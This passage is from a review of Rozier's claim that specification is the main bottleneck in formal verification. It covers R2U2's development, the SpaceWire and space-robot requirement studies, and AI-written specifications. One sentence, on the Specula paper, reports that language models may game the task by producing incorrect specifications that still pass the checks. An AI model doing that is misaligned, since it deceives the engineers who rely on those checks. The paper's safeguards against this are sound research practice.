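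Rozier considers two common ways of storing specifications and rejects both. Simulink, a widely used engineering package, was not designed for this, so using it this way is awkward and does not scale. New versions may also be unable to read old files, a serious drawback when an aircraft's specifications must last as long as the aircraft. SQL databases last longer and handle large amounts of data, but the links between specifications do not fit naturally into their tables, and following a chain of links means joining tables repeatedly, which is slow.

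The proposed alternative is a property graph, a network whose points (nodes) and connections (edges) can both carry data. Rozier defines it as G = (V, E, λ, μ), where V is the set of nodes, E is the collection of directed edges, λ labels each edge, and μ attaches named values to nodes and edges. Neo4j, a publicly available database, stores data in this form and can follow an edge in constant time, regardless of the graph's size.

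In Rozier's scheme for the magnetometer, a node can be a sensor signal, a true-or-false filter, a temporal observer with its formula, or a diagnosis with its probability table. An edge from one node to another means that the first takes the second as input. The diagnosis of a failed sensor takes input from certain observers, which take input from filters, which take input from signals. An engineer who replaces a sensor could follow the edges backward to find every formula and diagnosis that depends on it.

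The structure suits R2U2 well because its specifications already form such a network. The case against SQL is weaker, because Rozier gives no timings and any database could easily handle a set as small as the magnetometer's. The argument depends on how large these sets become and how often engineers need to follow long chains of links.

### What became of the patterns and the database

Rozier planned to define the five patterns formally, test them in experiments and measure the performance of the Neo4j scheme. No formal definitions or published evaluation of the database appear to have followed. A year later, Rozier and Schumann redrew the magnetometer graph to explain how R2U2's parts fit together, but they sorted an autopilot's requirements into the older categories of value checks, relationships and flight rules instead of the five patterns.

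In 2022 Rozier's group wrote and validated 14 specifications for a high-altitude balloon mission, then compared them with earlier ones for a sounding rocket, a drone traffic management system and a CubeSat (a small satellite). Four temporal subformulas recurred within and across the systems' specifications. The group measured how often each occurred and what resources it took to develop, and judged how hard it would be to automate.

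The four subformulas are pieces of logical notation, while the five functional patterns describe purposes, and one piece of notation can serve several purposes. In the table above, for example, □[0,3600] followed by a comparison expresses both a rate and a consistency check. Recurring notation is more useful for generating formulas automatically, which was the group's interest, while the functional patterns help an engineer decide what to monitor. Four aerospace systems are too few to show that the same subformulas would recur elsewhere.

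A project at Iowa State from 2021 to 2023, funded by the National Science Foundation, also planned to develop patterns for "hierarchical functional requirements", according to its summary on CPS-VO, a site for research on systems that combine software and physical parts. The project may have continued the 2016 plan, though the five patterns don't appear in the summary.

### R2U2 after 2016

Researchers later developed the tool much further. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* (2020), Kempa, Zhang and colleagues adapted it for a humanoid robot that NASA had sent to the International Space Station. The robot could not distinguish a faulty position sensor in its knee from a strong force on the joint, so for safety it froze mid-task and waited for ground controllers to find the cause.

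No new hardware would be launched, so the monitor had to fit into the space left on a chip beside the knee. R2U2 did not fit even in its smallest configuration, so Kempa and colleagues redesigned how it stores intermediate results. MLTL's time bounds let engineers calculate before launch how much storage a formula needs. To evaluate p ∧ □[0,10] q, the monitor has the value of p immediately but may have to wait ten steps for that of □[0,10] q, so it needs room for up to 11 values of p. With an unbounded □, there would be no limit on the storage needed. The new design also computes repeated parts of formulas only once and shares the results.

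The redesigned monitor distinguished the knee faults in real time with no false alarms. Kempa and colleagues tested it on Robonaut2 hardware borrowed from NASA, not on the robot in orbit.

Students at Iowa State provided two smaller cases. At a 2019 competition, their rocket's air brakes engaged before the motor had burned out, and the rocket crashed. In *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021) designed specifications to run on the rocket's small onboard computer and detect this fault. As with Swift, they already knew which fault to look for. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier added R2U2 to the university's first CubeSat because about a quarter of such satellites fail.

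After a survey of available tools, NASA also chose R2U2 for software that manages the Lunar Gateway, a space station designed to orbit the Moon. Specifications therefore had to be easier for other people to write. In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier give the example of a shared resource that exactly one task must be using whenever it is active. The old notation required three formulas, two of them long, with variables named a0 to a3. The new notation requires one short formula with readable names and a built-in "exactly one of" function.

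The new notation also adds a third verdict, "inactive", which the monitor reports instead of "true" when the resource is not in use. This helps with the vacuity problem described earlier, because an engineer can see when a requirement has held only because its condition never arose.

R2U2's current compiler, C2PO, builds on this work and can also check formulas for satisfiability before they reach the monitor. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) puts the compiler and monitor on a website. A user enters specifications and a sequence of input values, then steps forwards or backwards through time to see how the verdicts change. For example, a user could enter the faulty landing rule and a flight that ignores the command, and see that the verdict is still "true".

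Aurandt and colleagues report that the Playground has made R2U2 easier to adopt at NASA, Collins Aerospace and Kansas State University, but they give no measurements of whether people write better specifications with it. They still list the difficulty of eliciting formulas that accurately capture requirements as one obstacle to using monitors. The Playground helps once somebody has written a formula, but the user still has to think of a flight that would expose a mistake in it.

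## How the paper has been cited and how its claim has held up

### Citations and independent support

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 57 works citing Rozier's paper in mid-2026. It counts only the citations that publishers report to it, so the full number is probably higher. The count doesn't measure agreement with the paper's claim, and a paper with such a quotable title attracts citations from people who want to explain why their subject matters.

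Bögli, Rohani and colleagues' *Temporal Logics Meet Real-World Software Requirements* cites Rozier's paper once, in the introduction, for the claim that specification is a critical bottleneck in aerospace and other autonomous systems. It reviews work on specification patterns, including Dwyer's, but leaves out Rozier's five functional patterns. Other works that cite Rozier's paper include *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) and *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which concerns requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed.

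Some support for the claim comes from papers that don't cite Rozier. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) repeats the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial's remark that requirements documents are often badly written or missing, which matches Rozier's account of NASA. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) reports that real systems typically have no formal specifications. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of ways to learn LTL formulas from examples of behaviour, describes the availability of specifications as "widely regarded as a major bottleneck".

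The scarcity of formal specifications alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could come from lack of demand as well as from the difficulty of writing them. Engineers who don't use formal methods have no reason to write formal specifications.

### The SpaceWire requirements

After citing the paper in one sentence, Bögli and colleagues examine what happens when somebody formalizes real requirements. They took theirs from SpaceWire, a standard for the networks that carry data between a spacecraft's instruments, processors and memory. They selected the 89 requirements that describe how software behaves over time and left out others, such as those for the voltages a receiver must tolerate. A logician then translated each selected requirement into the simplest logic that could express it naturally, regardless of tool support.

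| Simplest suitable logic | Requirements | Example | Temporal operators per formula (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant: a single □ | 32 | Null detection is on whenever the receiver is on | 1.3 |
| LTL | 39 | The link sends no data characters until it has received a flow-control token | 3.2 |
| Bounded MTL, which adds time limits | 15 | An interrupt is acknowledged within a maximum time | 3.3 |
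| Signal Temporal Logic, for measured quantities | 3 | After a reset, the port runs at 10 ± 1 megabits per second | 1.7 |

(The mean for invariants should be exactly 1, so a few of those formulas must contain extra operators.)

Four-fifths of the requirements needed nothing beyond LTL. Bögli and colleagues count 86 that LTL could express if necessary, by unrolling time limits as described earlier. The formulas were also fairly shallow. When they are drawn as trees, with each operator above the parts it applies to, their average height is 3.0 for invariants and between 4.3 and 4.5 for the other logics. Bögli and colleagues conclude that researchers should pay more attention to simple logics and to translation between them, since more expressive logics usually have less tool support.

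If the logic is adequate and the formulas are small, the difficulty must lie elsewhere. One requirement concerns the first Null, a control code, to arrive without errors. The logician used a single proposition for this whole phrase. With two separate propositions, "the first Null has arrived" and "there was no error", the requirement could never be met if the first Null arrived with an error, because no later Null could be the first. This decision depends on understanding the protocol, and choosing a different logic would not have avoided it.

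Two of the published formulas also fail to match their English. The rule about flow-control tokens, slightly simplified, reads:

□(¬send U token_received)

In standard LTL, p U q requires q to happen eventually, so a link that never receives a token and correctly stays silent violates the formula. The usual fix is the "weak until" operator, which drops that requirement.

Another requirement says that a link in its reset state must wait 6.4 microseconds and then, if a signal called LinkDisable is off, move to a state called ErrorWait. The printed formula amounts to:

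□(◇[6.4,6.4] disable_off → X error_wait)

This formula requires the link to move at the next step if LinkDisable *will be* off 6.4 microseconds from now, so the move comes at the start of the wait instead of the end. The formula also omits the condition that the link is in its reset state, so a link that is running normally would violate it. Bögli and colleagues' complexity measures count symbols and nesting, so they cannot detect these mistakes.

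Bögli and colleagues' study supports Rozier's view that specification is hard even for experts, but it doesn't test her claim that specification is the biggest bottleneck. They didn't record working hours or build a system model to compare with the formulas. They also started from a published standard, whereas Rozier complains about projects where usable requirements don't exist.

### Patterns for space robots

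Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, had to do more to find requirements. They reviewed 30 sources and extracted 116 requirements from 14 of them, covering systems such as the Perseverance rover and the Astrobee robots on the International Space Station. The English requirements often omitted timing, so they inferred it from mission descriptions. They wrote each requirement in FRETish, a structured form of English. Like Rozier, they call specification "a huge bottleneck".

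An existing catalogue of 28 robotics patterns covered many of the requirements, and Etumi and colleagues added five new patterns: one for mission phases, two for communication, and two for keeping a robot inside a perimeter or outside a forbidden zone. They also interviewed experts with space experience about the new patterns' benefits and limitations. The phase pattern, in which the end of each phase triggers the next, closely resembles Rozier's "control sequences", but Etumi and colleagues judge its novelty against the robotics catalogue.

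A pattern gives a formula its structure, but the engineer still has to fill it in correctly. For example, one requirement is that small satellites called SPHERES stay inside a two-metre cube. The catalogue's version is x < 2, y < 2 and z < 2, with no lower limits. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 2 inside the cube, a satellite that drifts out to x = −1 still satisfies the formula.

### Other candidates for the main obstacle

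Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, list scarce expertise, scalability, results that are hard to interpret, uncertain environments and cost as obstacles. Their example is a car that monitors its driver with cameras, combines that data with data from street cameras in Modena, and takes over if the driver becomes drowsy. Different companies may supply the car's components and keep their inner workings secret.

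Scalability is the most serious rival to specification as the biggest bottleneck. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so exhaustive checking may become impossible. Rozier's argument assumes that proof tools can handle full-scale systems, as they did in the air traffic studies. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence against relying on that assumption. In its experiments, language models wrote properties from requirements documents, and most of the verifications that didn't finish were stopped by solver timeouts, not by wrong properties.

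That result is limited as a comparison because the experiments began with written requirements, so somebody had already done part of the specification work. The count of unfinished verifications also excludes any wrong property that the solver proved. The paper warns that its system, which has no human review, can carry misunderstandings of the requirements through to the end.

The usual remedy for poor scalability shifts some of the work from proof to specification. Engineers can divide a system into components, state what each assumes about its surroundings and guarantees in return, and then verify these smaller pieces. Burgio and colleagues point out that the method depends on accurate assumptions, which are hard to ensure.

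Dealing with uncertain environments is already largely a specification problem. Sogokon and colleagues discuss attempts to turn regulations for human pilots and drivers into formulas. The British Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and Sogokon and colleagues consider formalizing all of them impractical. One team formalized three short passages for a pilotless aircraft, including the duty to turn right when approaching another aircraft head-on. Under a German rule, a driver who changes lanes to overtake must not "endanger" those behind, so another team had to decide exactly what counts as endangering them. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, likewise defined "reasonable care". Critics objected that the resulting rules ensure that the car is not to blame for an accident but do not ensure that it avoids accidents altogether.

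The need for expertise is partly a specification problem too, since engineers need training in logic to write formulas, but they also need skill to run the tools and understand the results. A counterexample shows that something is wrong but not what to change. In a large user study of students learning formal specification, Alcino Cunha found that showing them the exact location of an error improved their immediate performance, but none of the hints tested, including counterexamples, improved what they retained.

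Other obstacles would remain even if engineers had perfect specifications. Luckcuck and Farrell (2019), in *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list resistance to adoption, missing tools, the difficulty of combining methods, and the gap between a verified model and the code that runs. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) adds that proofs may not give regulators the evidence they expect. The experience of Bögli and colleagues supports the complaint about tools. They struggled to compile a table of tools for each logic because many were prototypes with unclear documentation of what they accept.

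None of these authors measures how much time or money each obstacle takes up. Their lists show that specification is not the only serious candidate for the biggest bottleneck, but they cannot show which candidate is the biggest.

### Components that learn from data

Rozier's abstract begins with "AI-enhanced control", but the paper has no worked example with a learned component. Its examples concern protocols, sensors and conventional flight software, where engineers can name the conditions that matter. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians takes millions of pixel values as input. The requirement "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" is easy to write, but nobody can write a formula that defines "a pedestrian is ahead" in terms of those pixels.

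Researchers discussed this problem in September 2025 at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, collects the talks and discussions. Ekaterina Komendantskaya called the problem "a missing spec", because training produces a component without any statement of what it should do. Sometimes the surrounding system supplies a specification. For example, engineers may know the minimum safe distance from an obstacle or the maximum safe dose of a drug, and can require the network to respect it. Komendantskaya's team used the specification language Vehicle to verify a simple simulated car with a neural controller and imperfect information about its position.

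This works when the network's inputs are meaningful quantities such as distance. For images, Matthew Dwyer, who also published the 1998 pattern collection, proposed learning the condition. Engineers describe the relevant scenes in English, train a model to generate images that fit the description, and check how the system responds to them. The images satisfy the condition only with high probability, so the method provides systematic testing rather than proof. The generator is also learned, and its mistakes become part of the specification.

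Burgio and colleagues describe a further complication, using the example of a drowsiness detector that may predict, with a certain confidence, that the driver will fall asleep in five minutes. An ordinary monitor needs a proposition to be true or false, so the engineers have to decide how much confidence is enough or use a logic that handles probabilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) raises the related questions of how specifications can represent uncertainty and context, and how they should change when a system meets unforeseen conditions. Ten years after Rozier's paper, it still describes a "persistent specification bottleneck".

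Taylor Johnson proposed at Dagstuhl that researchers try to verify a small open language model with about a billion parameters. Verifying a neural network means proving that every input in one set leads to an output in another. For a model that answers questions on any subject, researchers first have to decide what those sets should be.

### When AI writes the code, the specification or the proof

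Chechik and colleagues expect that generating code automatically from high-level specifications will probably become the dominant way to develop software, which would make writing and maintaining good specifications an essential skill for engineers. Rozier had made a related point about synthesis, but synthesis tools guarantee that their output satisfies the specification, while language models do not. When AI writes the code, the specification therefore serves both as instructions for the model and as a standard for checking the result.

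Not all of the seminar's participants accepted that this requires formal specifications. In "vibe coding", a developer describes a program in ordinary language and keeps giving feedback until the result seems right, so the history of prompts serves as the specification. One working group left open whether vibe coding still needs traditional specifications. Others replied that unstructured prompts are poorly suited to debugging and maintaining complex software. Most of the participants study specification professionally, so their confidence in its importance is not strong evidence.

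AI that writes specifications poses a stronger challenge to Rozier's claim. *Specula* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that develop formal specifications for existing software without human intervention. The same researchers had previously spent months writing such specifications for systems such as ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of computers. If this approach works widely, it will remove much of the labour Rozier described for existing software.

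However, *Specula* uses "specification" to mean both system models and the invariants they should satisfy, so part of the saving applies to the system model, M. *Specula* also starts from code, so Rozier's objection to specification mining applies to it too. The paper warns that language models may game the task, for instance by producing an incorrect specification that passes the checks, and it includes safeguards against this.

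New designs have no code to start from. In a 2025 talk, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed described giving people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. In preliminary results, the people reformulated the problem several times before formalizing it. The agents wrote well-formed documents but settled details too early, lost track of context and let errors in meaning spread. Castillo-Effen calls these documents "specifictions". AI agents have improved since the talk, so these failures may not last.

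Even if proofs take less work, people still need to check what has been proved. In *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study of people who prove programs correct, one participant said that after a successful proof "you have to know that your specification is good". Another found specifications harder to understand than code. Eight participants hoped that AI would help write specifications and proofs, and one expected it to change the balance of costs and benefits. If AI reduces the work of proving faster than the work of checking specifications, specification will take up a larger share of the remaining work, even if the total falls.

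Checking already takes up a large share of the work in some projects. Pamela Zave, who builds formal models of computer networks, told the Dagstuhl seminar that 62% of the code in one of her models exists only to validate it. Most of the properties in the larger air traffic study were also for validation. AI could reduce this work as well, and Zave's working group suggested that experts use language models to find unusual cases they had overlooked. The group advised against non-experts using AI to build models of a field, because they cannot tell whether its answers are right.
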